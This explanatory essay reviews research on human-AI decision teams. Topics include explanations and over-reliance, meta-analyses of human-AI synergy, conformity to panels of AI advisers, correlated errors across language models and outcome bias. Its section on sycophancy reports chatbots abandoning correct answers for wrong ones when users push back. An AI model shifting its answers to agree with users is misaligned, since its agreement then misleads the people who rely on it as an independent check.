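*Beyond AI advice* compared the tree with 16 conditions in which people saw AI explanations. The tree did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three losses were in the hotel reviews, where a second human did little better than chance. The largest loss, six points, was against people who saw the AI's answer and a statement of how accurate it was.

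The count of 11 overstates the evidence against explanations. In three of those conditions, people saw highlighted words or example reviews but not the AI's answer, so they had no advice to take. In four others, the tree's chance of being more than one point better was only slightly above 50%.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone had advice from GPT-5.1, on cars chosen so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. But people rejected wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations seem to have made people more willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it.

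This still made them slightly more accurate, because most of the advice was right. With an AI that was usually wrong, the same effect could have made them less accurate. Accuracy in the four groups ranged from 61.8 to 66.9 percent, so all of them would have done better by accepting every recommendation. (The acceptance rates here are not hit rates, because the participants gave no initial opinion.)

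Explanations can mislead experts too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions alone, then again after seeing an answer with links to medical sources from CORA, an AI that ran on Llama-4 Scout. The physicians also rated whether the sources supported CORA's answer.

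| Physician's view of CORA's sources | Took right advice after a wrong answer | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one supported its answer | 76.9% | 34.8% |
| None supported its answer | 34.0% | 92.0% |
| All cases | 64.3% | 64.6% |

Checking the sources was sensible, because CORA was right more often when the sources supported its answer. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to judge that its sources supported it. In a randomised study described in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

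### Beating the person or beating the better of the two

In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with CORA's advice. However, the paper's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, so the physicians would have done better by always following it. They rejected 31 of its wrong answers when their own were right, but they also failed to take 61 of its right answers when their own were wrong.

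Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found the same pattern when they combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They called it "augmentation" when people with AI beat people alone, and "synergy" when people with AI beat both people alone and AI alone. Synergy is the harder test and corresponds to complementarity.

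They measured both with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, a fairly large difference, but did 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The shortfall was 0.27 in tasks that involved choosing among fixed options. In tasks such as writing, the combination was 0.19 ahead, although that could be due to chance. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

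What mattered most was who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. They give an example from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used AI systems with the same accuracy for different tasks:

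| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Part of this pattern has a simpler explanation. People who mostly keep their own answers will end up close to their own accuracy, so they will usually fall short of an AI that is much more accurate than they are. If people had taken the same 34 percent of right advice and 20 percent of wrong advice in both tasks, and all errors were independent, they would have scored 63.2 percent on the reviews, well below the AI, and 81.3 percent on the birds, slightly above both the AI and people alone. But people actually reached 90 percent on the birds, so they must also have been good at telling when the AI was right, which supports Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion, at least for this task.

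Better AI systems have not changed the overall result. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* limited to generative AI, such as chatbots. They used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, which is needed to tell whether the person added anything. The update also found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas the earlier analysis had found no significant difference. This fits the used-car experiment, in which explanations improved people's accuracy by leading them to accept more advice. But the experiments with and without explanations may have differed in other ways, and the researchers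 checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

### The case that people can learn

Defenders of leaving the final decision to a person can reply that most experiments give people little chance to learn to judge the AI's advice. A radiologist who has used the same system for a year may know that it often mistakes scars for tumours. Someone who has seen 30 cases in an online study, without learning which answers were right, can't have learned such a pattern.

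In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people were told the right answers as they went. People who had both explanations and this feedback beat the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.30, while those who had explanations without feedback fell short by 0.31. The idea is that explanations become useful once people can check which kinds of reasons tend to accompany wrong answers.

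This finding is promising, but it is based on 24 results with both explanations and feedback, and the uncertainty interval around the 0.30 includes zero. None of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have had easier tasks or more motivated participants.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did vary it randomly, in an experiment with 420 psychology students. Some of the students chatted with an AI assistant about five reasoning questions. On the first four, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it argued for a wrong answer to the question on which the student had been most confidently right. The table shows how often it talked the student out of the right answer:

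| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students learned the right answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the right answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded students at least as much as one that had always been right. With feedback, students quickly learned which assistant to trust. This shows that feedback can correct people's general willingness to take advice.

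However, the 67 percent is a failure rate. Students who had learned that their assistant was reliable were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong. They had learned to judge whether an adviser was good overall, but a doctor who works with a single, usually reliable AI needs to recognise when its advice is bad. Four questions may be too few to learn that, and the assistants' errors had no pattern because the researchers assigned the answer each assistant argued for. Real systems often make mistakes on recognisable kinds of cases, although an update can change which kinds.

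People are better at telling good AI advice from bad when they know something about the question. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, students started with a question they felt sure about. When the assistant contradicted them, they switched to its answer 84 percent of the time if it was right and 57 percent if it was wrong. On questions they felt unsure about, they couldn't tell the difference. In the first experiment, which used GPT-4.5, they switched to the assistant's answer 76 percent of the time when it was right and 82 percent when it was wrong. This is a problem for people who ask an AI for help because they don't know the answer, but it gives some support for letting experts make the final decision.

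The 46 physicians were better at telling good AI advice from bad than participants in the ten datasets, with a discrimination of 0.74 compared with 0.43. Their hit rate was 64.3 percent and their false alarm rate 35.4 percent, with almost no response bias. The trivia players were also good at recognising a right answer once an AI had suggested it. But in the example of the 70 percent doctor and the 80 percent AI, someone with the physicians' rates would be right only about 80.5 percent of the time, which is about the same as the AI alone and still below the tree.

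In many jobs, feedback is also slow or one-sided. A dermatologist gets a laboratory result for each lesion she removes, but if she wrongly rejects the AI's warning and leaves a lesion alone, she may not find out for years, or ever. She will therefore learn more about the AI's false alarms than about the cancers it correctly flagged, which could make her trust it too little.

Another defence is to change the adviser instead of the person. *The Value of AI Advice* tests an AI adviser that withholds some of its recommendations and learns each expert's strengths and how readily that expert accepts advice. The tests used real data but partly simulated the human behaviour, so it is still unclear whether doctors would respond as the model predicts.

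### An experiment that could settle the matter

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first with clinicians who gave their own opinion first. Both groups scored higher on diagnosis than clinicians with conventional resources, by 9.9 and 6.8 points respectively, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The trial didn't test the tree, so it doesn't show whether either form of advice would beat it.

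A better test would take place in ordinary work. A group of hospitals could randomly assign skin lesions to one of three arrangements, using the same AI and the same pool of doctors:

1. One doctor records an initial opinion, sees the AI's answer and makes the final call.
2. A doctor and the AI judge separately, and a second doctor who has seen neither answer decides if they differ.
3. One doctor makes the final call after seeing the AI's answer, but a second doctor reviews the case whenever the first overrules the AI.

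The third arrangement would show whether the tree's advantage comes from independent judgments or just from the extra doctor. The hospitals would also have to record the AI's answer in every case, to calculate how it would have done alone. They would need to follow up the lesions that nobody removed and tell the doctors the results. The trial should run for at least several months, since the main argument for giving a person the final call is that people improve with practice.

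If the advised doctors are right 80 percent of the time, a trial would need about 1,150 cases in each arrangement to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 4.45 percentage points. In practice it would need more, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. A trial in cancer screening would need far more, because most people screened are healthy.

If the advised doctors became as accurate as the tree as they gained experience, that would be strong evidence for giving doctors the final call. If they remained less accurate even when a second doctor reviewed their decisions to overrule the AI, hospitals that care mainly about accuracy should prefer separate judgments. If the AI alone did better than all three arrangements, choosing either the final call or separate judgments would require a reason other than accuracy, such as responsibility or the patient's values.

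## Whether agreement among members is evidence or conformity

Teams tend to feel more confident when their members agree, and sometimes that confidence is justified. The doctor in the earlier example is right 70 percent of the time, and the AI system is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and they answer yes-or-no questions whose two answers are equally likely beforehand, both are right in 56 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 6 percent (0.3 × 0.2). They therefore agree in 62 percent of cases, and when they agree they are right about 90 percent of the time (56/62).

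If the AI always repeats the doctor's opinion, the two always agree and are right 70 percent of the time, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the doctor's opinion. The table shows what happens when the AI copies the doctor in some cases and judges the rest independently.

| Cases in which the AI copies the doctor | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
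| None | 62% | 90% |
| 20% | 70% | 84% |
| 50% | 81% | 78% |
| All | 100% | 70% |

Copying makes agreement more common and less informative. Someone who knows only how often the doctor and the AI agree could easily draw the wrong conclusion, because the pair that agrees most often is the least reliable when it agrees. Disagreement remains as informative as before, because an AI that copies the doctor half the time contradicts the doctor only in cases it judged for itself. It is still right in 63 percent of their disagreements (24/38).

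### Why people go along with others

Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people adopt the others' answer because they think the others are more likely to be right, from normative conformity, in which they go along to be accepted or to avoid trouble. In Solomon Asch's experiments, participants repeated a plainly wrong answer in 37 percent of the trials in which everyone else in the room had given it.

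A doctor who changes her answer because her colleagues are usually right is doing a rough version of the calculation above, and she goes wrong only if she overestimates how accurate or independent they are. But if she signs only because a senior colleague has signed, her signature adds no evidence.

An AI system can't promote anyone or exclude them from the group, so one might expect it to cause little normative conformity. *More Isn't Always Better* reviews earlier experiments with robots and virtual characters, which mostly fit this expectation. People conformed less to robots than to other people on simple perceptual tasks. They conformed more to robots when the answer was uncertain, as when judging someone's emotions.

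### Panels of AI advisers

*More Isn't Always Better*, published in March 2026, tested whether several AI advisers have more influence than one. Its 348 participants each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. In the main study, 260 people each had one, three or five advisers. The advisers were small statistical models called decision trees, each right on 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o only put their reasons into ordinary language.

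Participants' first answers were right 64 percent of the time on average. In the income task, final accuracy was 70.6 percent with one adviser and 73.7 percent with three. In the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 percent. The number of advisers made no significant difference to accuracy in the reoffending task, and five advisers were no better than three in any task.

How the advisers were divided mattered more than how many there were. The next table covers cases where people had three advisers and a majority contradicted their first answer.

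| Task | Panel | Switched to the majority when it was right | Switched to the majority when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Two against one | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Two against one | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Two against one | 37% | 35% |

Unanimity made people more willing to accept the panel's answer, whether or not it was right. In signal detection terms, it changed their response bias but barely improved their discrimination. In two of the tasks, people gave in to a unanimous panel slightly more often when it was wrong, but each person saw few such cases, so the difference may be due to chance. Accepting unanimous advice was still reasonable, because unanimous panels were usually right.

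The experiment used five advisers, so its results can be compared with a calculation of how much a majority should count. If the advisers' errors were independent, each vote for an answer would cancel one vote against it, and a three-to-two majority would provide exactly as much evidence as one adviser's vote.

| Advisers contradicting the participant | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating | Chance the majority is right, if errors are independent |
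| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single AI | 54% | 33% | 43% | 70% |
| Five against none | 88% | 67% | 65% | 99% |
| Four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% | 93% |
| Three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% | 70% |

One dissenter significantly reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks, to about the level for a single adviser. People followed a three-to-two majority even less than they followed one AI, and their accuracy did not improve in those cases. The researchers attributed this to confusion, and participants' confidence fell when the panel was nearly evenly split. But a close split may also mark a hard case, in which hesitating is sensible. The advisers had all learned from the same 500 examples, so their errors were probably linked, and the last column probably overstates the value of a large majority.

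There was little sign of normative conformity. Participants' average ratings of how much the AI pressured them were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Only one of the nine groups showed a link between feeling more pressure and switching more, and one such link could easily occur by chance. The other 88 participants had three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone, but these features made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. One person complained that "the third agent, William, felt a bit pushy".

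### Groups compared with individuals

People in a group also influence each other, so an AI's advice can spread between members. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of groups with individuals. They asked 93 people working alone and 92 groups of two or three to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts have used. Groups talked by text chat and couldn't move on until all members had chosen the same answer.

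| | Individuals | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in reliance is clear. Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, by 13 percentage points when it was right and 15 when it was wrong. This hardly affected their accuracy because the AI, COMPAS, was right on only 56.7 percent of the cases. If groups and individuals had each followed an 80 percent accurate AI at the rates they followed COMPAS, groups would have been right about 67 percent of the time and individuals 60 percent. With a 40 percent accurate AI, groups would have done slightly worse than individuals. Groups' greater reliance is therefore a problem only if the AI is inaccurate or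 if the organisation is counting on the group to catch the AI's mistakes.

The chat logs suggest one reason for it. Some groups that couldn't agree used the AI as a tiebreaker. "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," wrote one participant. Requiring consensus made this more likely, especially in the 43 of 92 groups that had only two members, where any disagreement was a deadlock. A unanimous answer reached this way shows only that the members wanted to finish. Other groups opened the discussion with the AI's prediction or cited it to support their own view.

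Groups had some advantages. Those that correctly rejected the AI's prediction were more confident than individuals who did so. Individuals were 14 points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, while the gap for groups was under two points. Groups whose members had more varied ways of judging the cases relied on the AI less, but were no more accurate. One weakness in the comparison between groups and individuals is that 22 of the 93 individuals worked alone only because the researchers couldn't find them a group.

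Later studies suggest that groups don't always defer to AI. The trivia teams seldom gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one, and Zercher and colleagues' teams distrusted an AI whose facts nobody could confirm. The essay-grading committees did use AESER as a tiebreaker, much as the chat groups used COMPAS. Members who know the subject probably need a tiebreaker less than members who are guessing. But none of these later studies compared groups with individuals on the same task, so Chiang and colleagues' result still hasn't been properly tested with a strong AI and knowledgeable people.

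### Second opinions

If a group's agreement is suspect, a team might ask someone outside the group. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which people decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave them its answer on all 20 reviews and was right on 15. Some participants also saw the answer of another person, who had judged the reviews without seeing the AI's answers.

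In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, with no significant effect on accuracy. In the paper's statistical model, a typical participant without a second opinion followed the AI about 87 percent of the time when it was right and 79 percent when it was wrong. When a second opinion contradicted the AI, these figures fell to roughly 67 to 73 percent and 49 to 59 percent. The drop was larger when the AI was wrong, but it was wrong on only five reviews and right on 15, so the gains and losses in accuracy largely cancelled out.

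Participants did not follow the AI more when a second opinion supported it, so they gave agreement no extra weight even when it came from someone who had judged separately. They also paid attention to poor advisers. In one condition, the second opinions matched the AI's answers only 30 percent of the time. Since the AI was right on 75 percent of the reviews, these advisers could have been right on at most 55 percent (the 25 percent that the AI got wrong plus the 30 percent on which they agreed with it). Yet when these advisers contradicted a correct AI answer, participants became noticeably less likely to accept it.

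In the second experiment, some of the 516 participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI. The opinions were the same regardless of the label, which made no significant difference. Two of the four groups with second opinions were less accurate than people who received none.

In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a second opinion. Only about a third of those given the option ever used it. Among the 31 who requested one from advisers who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47 percent, compared with 61 percent among similar people without the option, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the similar group, a difference that could be due to chance.

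These are weak grounds for abandoning second opinions. The median participant in the first experiment spent 176 seconds on the whole task, which included at least 5,600 words of reviews. Most people can't have read the reviews properly, so they could do little except compare the advice. A doctor who knows why a colleague disagrees with the AI can look at the photograph again. The tree in the earlier sections also uses a second opinion, but it lets the second person decide instead of asking the first to weigh that opinion.

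### Devil's advocates

Some teams appoint a member to argue against the emerging answer, so that a consensus has to survive at least one challenge. People are often unconvincing in this role because they don't believe what they are saying, and they may worry about annoying the others. That worry is less likely to hold back an AI system, which has no standing in the group to lose.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this with 120 groups, again using predictions of reoffending. Each member first made a private prediction. The group then saw a prediction from an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case and decided by majority. Most groups also had a devil's advocate running on GPT-3.5, which argued against either RiskComp or the group's initial majority. It either posted three short criticisms at the start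 or joined in throughout the discussion. The interactive version classified each message and replied only to those that argued for the side it was meant to oppose.

Only the interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate. The improvement was 0.135 standard deviations, at most about seven percentage points, and the lower end of the margin of error was almost zero. The study tested four designs with fewer than 30 groups for each, so one such result is not strong evidence. The advocates that argued against the group's own majority had no significant effect.

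Groups most needed help with Black defendants who had few prior crimes. The researchers had trained RiskComp without examples of such defendants, and it was right on only 37.5 percent of them in the experiment. But the advocate's benefit came mainly from the other defendants. Arguing against a weak AI is also easier to justify than arguing against a strong one. RiskComp was right on about 56 percent of the cases, so an advocate opposing it argued for the right answer nearly half the time. If the AI were 95 percent accurate, the advocate would argue for the wrong answer in 19 cases out of 20.

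Groups with the most successful advocate made the most accurate decisions but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that people can also like a devil's advocate. Its 12 groups each had three "senior" members and one "junior" member, whose pay partly depended on the seniors. As the advocate, GPT-4o posted a counterargument about every eight messages. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction rose from 5.10 to 5.55 for the process and from 5.31 to 5.89 for the outcome.

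Lee and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and their tasks, such as choosing whom to promote, had no correct answer. The juniors did not feel significantly safer speaking up. One of them said the AI showed they weren't alone in having a different opinion, while a senior member reported ignoring it more and more. The two studies suggest that a team shouldn't judge a devil's advocate by whether members enjoyed the discussion, because it may improve the decision while making them feel worse about it.

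### AI systems that make the same mistakes

Asking several AI systems seems like an easy way to get independent opinions, but they may share training data, methods and blind spots. For numerical estimates, a simple formula gives the cost. If *n* estimates have equally large errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

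effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five estimates and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent estimates is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. If each estimate is typically off by 10 units, the average of the five is off by about 8.2, compared with about 4.5 if the errors were independent. Adding more estimates barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

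Votes need a different calculation, but measurements on language models show a similar loss. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, cite a study by Kohli in which nine AI judges carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. Their own work, from November 2026, tested how often two models both accept the same false claim. They used 15 models with downloadable weights, from very small ones to one with 405 billion parameters. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then

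shared errors = pq + r × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Two models would accept some of the same false claims by chance, and more if their errors were positively correlated. Suppose each model accepts 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both models would accept 4 percent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8 percent.

A common remedy is to pair models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues found that this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when they used a simple classifier to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. In the example, that would reduce shared errors only from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. In the actual data, shared errors fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. Choosing more accurate models reduces shared errors more. If two models each accepted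 10 percent of false claims, both would accept the same false claim only 4.2 percent of the time, even with the higher correlation.

In the models' written answers, a pair accepted 13.3 percent of false claims on average, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. Up to 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false. A team can detect some of these errors without knowing the right answers by asking about a claim and its opposite separately. If both models accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they share an error. This check cannot distinguish agreement on the truth from cases in which both models consistently choose the wrong side.

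In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got an exam question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. The comparison slightly favors the best model, because a user would have to know in advance which one it was. Under Condorcet's theorem, adding voters is sure to help only if their errors are independent, and these models' errors clearly were not.

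*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. Agreement between more accurate models can still be stronger evidence overall because they make fewer mistakes, but a second model is less likely to expose the mistakes that remain.

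### AI systems that agree with the user

Models can share errors without interacting with anyone. Sycophancy, by contrast, occurs in conversation, when an AI system shifts its answer towards the user's stated view. Participants in Maier and colleagues' donation experiment rated chatbots as more sycophantic than human advisers, but these ratings don't measure how often chatbots shift their answers to agree with users.

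In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three chatbots, including GPT-4o, questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed their answers. The chatbots changed their answers in 58 percent of cases, moving from a wrong answer to the right one in about 44 percent of all cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15 percent. Moving to the right answer is useful if the model recognised a good argument, but if it would have accepted any objection, its agreement is not evidence that the answer is right. These models are old by late 2026 standards, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

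The effect on a team follows from the table at the start of this section. Suppose the 80 percent accurate AI adopts the 70 percent accurate doctor's answer in half of their disagreements, regardless of who is right. The result is the same as if it had copied her in half of all cases. They now agree 81 percent of the time. When they agree, they are right 78 percent of the time instead of 90 percent. In 12 percent of all cases, the AI abandons a correct answer.

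### Whether to ask the AI before or after forming a view

A doctor who wants an independent check should write down her own view first, then ask the AI without revealing it. The AI may shift towards her opinion if she states it in the question, and she may shift towards the AI's answer if she reads it before forming her own. If she adopts the AI's answer in half of all cases and judges the rest alone, the answers they agree on are right 84 percent of the time. If she always adopts it, that figure falls to 80 percent, which is the AI's own accuracy.

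The order may matter less for the accuracy of her final decision, since the trial in *From Tool to Teammate* found no clear difference between the two.

A clinician who withholds her opinion from the AI should still share the facts behind it. She should tell it that the patient injured the spot last week, but not that she therefore thinks the lesion is benign. She can also ask how likely the lesion is to be malignant instead of asking whether she is right to think it harmless. To test for sycophancy, she can present the same case in two separate conversations, saying in one that she suspects cancer and in the other that she doesn't. If the AI agrees with her both times, its agreement is not evidence about the lesion.

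Once both answers are on record, arguing with the AI does no harm, and its objections may be useful. If it then changes its answer, she should treat the change as a response to her argument, not as a second vote. Similarly, if three doctors each consult the same chatbot before they meet, their unanimous diagnosis may reflect little more than the chatbot's opinion. They would probably learn more from a fourth doctor who hasn't used it than from a second chatbot.

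## Why a good outcome does not show that the decision was reached well

Suppose a doctor on a human-AI team orders the removal of a skin lesion, and the laboratory finds that it was malignant. The result was good, but whether the choice was sound depends on what she could have known beforehand. If every sign pointed to a harmless mole and she ordered the operation because she had mixed up two photographs, she was lucky. Even if the evidence supported surgery, the team may not have reached its decision properly. For example, a second doctor who was supposed to judge the case separately may have simply copied the AI system's answer.

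A sound decision can also end badly. A doctor who puts the chance of cancer at 30 percent and orders a biopsy will usually find no cancer, but most patients would still want her to order it.

### How often luck favours the worse process

Suppose one decision process is right 80 percent of the time and another 70 percent, with independent errors. On a single case, only the better process is right 24 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.3), and only the worse process is right 14 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.2). In the other 62 percent, both are right or both are wrong. Someone who tried both on one case would usually learn nothing about which is better, and about one time in seven the result would make the worse process look better.

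It takes many cases to tell which process is better. After 10 cases, the worse process is ahead about 22 percent of the time. This falls to about 10 percent after 50 cases and 4 percent after 100. A team would need roughly 300 cases to have a good chance of showing that the difference was not due to luck.

A single result gives a little information about which process a team used. If an observer thinks the team was equally likely to have used either process, a right answer should raise the probability that it used the better one from 50 to 53 percent, and a wrong answer should lower it to 40 percent. People tend to infer much more than this from a single result.

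### Outcome bias

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The students rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded, even though they knew everything the decision-maker knew, so the result gave them no further evidence about the quality of the choice.

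Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this case with 692 people and found a larger difference:

| Study and decision-maker | Rating if the operation succeeded | Rating if it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baron and Hershey, physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
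| Aiyer and colleagues, patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The difference may have grown because each person in the newer study saw only one version, while many of the original students saw both and said they had repeated their earlier rating.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but they showed outcome bias too. In the replication, only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and they also rated the successful decision higher than the unsuccessful one (1.71 compared with 0.96). Most of the others thought that outcomes should count, so their ratings reflect an opinion about how to judge decisions, not just a failure to follow their own principles.

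People even judge a choice by what the alternative would have brought. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chose a certain $200 over an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, although he got $200 either way. A doctor who overrules an AI system is in a similar position, because anyone who reviews the case can see what the system recommended.

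Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision when an investigator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. That is why it makes sense to investigate an accident more closely than a routine success. Once the investigator has all the information that the decision-maker had, it is a mistake to keep judging the decision by its result.

Liking the process doesn't prevent this bias. In a 2010 experiment on risk management, members of the public had trouble separating how a decision was made from how it turned out, even when they strongly preferred the process. A hospital that carefully consults patients before adopting an AI system may still get little credit for this if the system then misses a cancer.

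Poker players use the term "resulting" to criticize judging a play by its result. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) recommends judging a decision by whether it fits the facts, fits the values of those it serves, is practical and can adapt to new information. An observer can assess all four before the result is known.

### Two groups with similar consensus and different leaders

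When there is no right answer, observers may treat strong agreement as the good result. Agreement reveals little about how the group reached it. In the shape-description game by Chen and colleagues, for example, the consensus score measures only the average similarity of the 24 members' final descriptions.

| AI agents in the group | Consensus score | Who moved further towards the other side's initial descriptions |
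| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.695 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.751 | Agents, though this could be chance |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.534 | People |
| 12 (50%) | 0.594 | People |
| 18 (75%) | 0.725 | People |

When there were three agents, they adapted to the people, and the group agreed slightly more than an all-human group. With eight or 12, people moved towards the agents, but the group as a whole agreed much less. With 18, agreement was strong again, but this time the people adapted to the agents.

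The groups agreed on very different descriptions. Common words in the group with three agents included "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". Chen and colleagues had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how far each description compared the shape to something in the real world. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18. Descriptions from the group with 18 agents also treated the shape less as a whole (0.35 compared with 0.69) and never portrayed it as doing anything.

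The agents had influence partly because they started with similar descriptions and changed them little, while people adapted more in the early rounds. To test this, the researchers gave new instructions to the agents in a group that was one third AI. Agents told to stick to their wording reduced consensus by about 10 percent but had more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions. Agents told to imitate their partners had less influence over those ideas and did not significantly change consensus.

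The researchers also replaced these agents with a smaller, weaker model. Consensus rose from 0.534 to 0.725, the same score as in the group with 18 stronger agents. The weaker agents could not keep their descriptions consistent, so the people converged more easily among themselves. The score alone does not distinguish this group from the one in which the agents led.

In groups that were up to half AI, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. In the group with 18 agents, this preference reversed, although that group had only six people.

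Some of these results are weaker than they look. The paper reports that agents contributed 60.7 percent of the final words when they made up a third of the group. This score already adjusts for the number of agents, so it is only modestly above the 50 percent that would mean agents and people had equal influence for their numbers. Judging by the participant numbers, there was also only one group for each proportion, and every group described the same shape. Members of a group influence each other, so tests that treat them as separate observations make the differences look more certain than they are. The drop in consensus at 33 and 50 percent may be peculiar to those two groups. This doesn't affect the point about the score itself, because an average of similarities contains no information about who adapted to whom.

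### A majority for each reason and against the conclusion

A vote can also hide the members' reasoning. Suppose two doctors and a chatbot are deciding whether to operate on a patient. All three agree that the team should do so only if the lesion is malignant and the patient is strong enough for surgery.

| | Malignant? | Strong enough? | Operate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
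| Second doctor | No | Yes | No |
| AI system | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. The team operates if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes directly on whether to operate. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Lawyers know it from courts with several judges and call it the doctrinal paradox.

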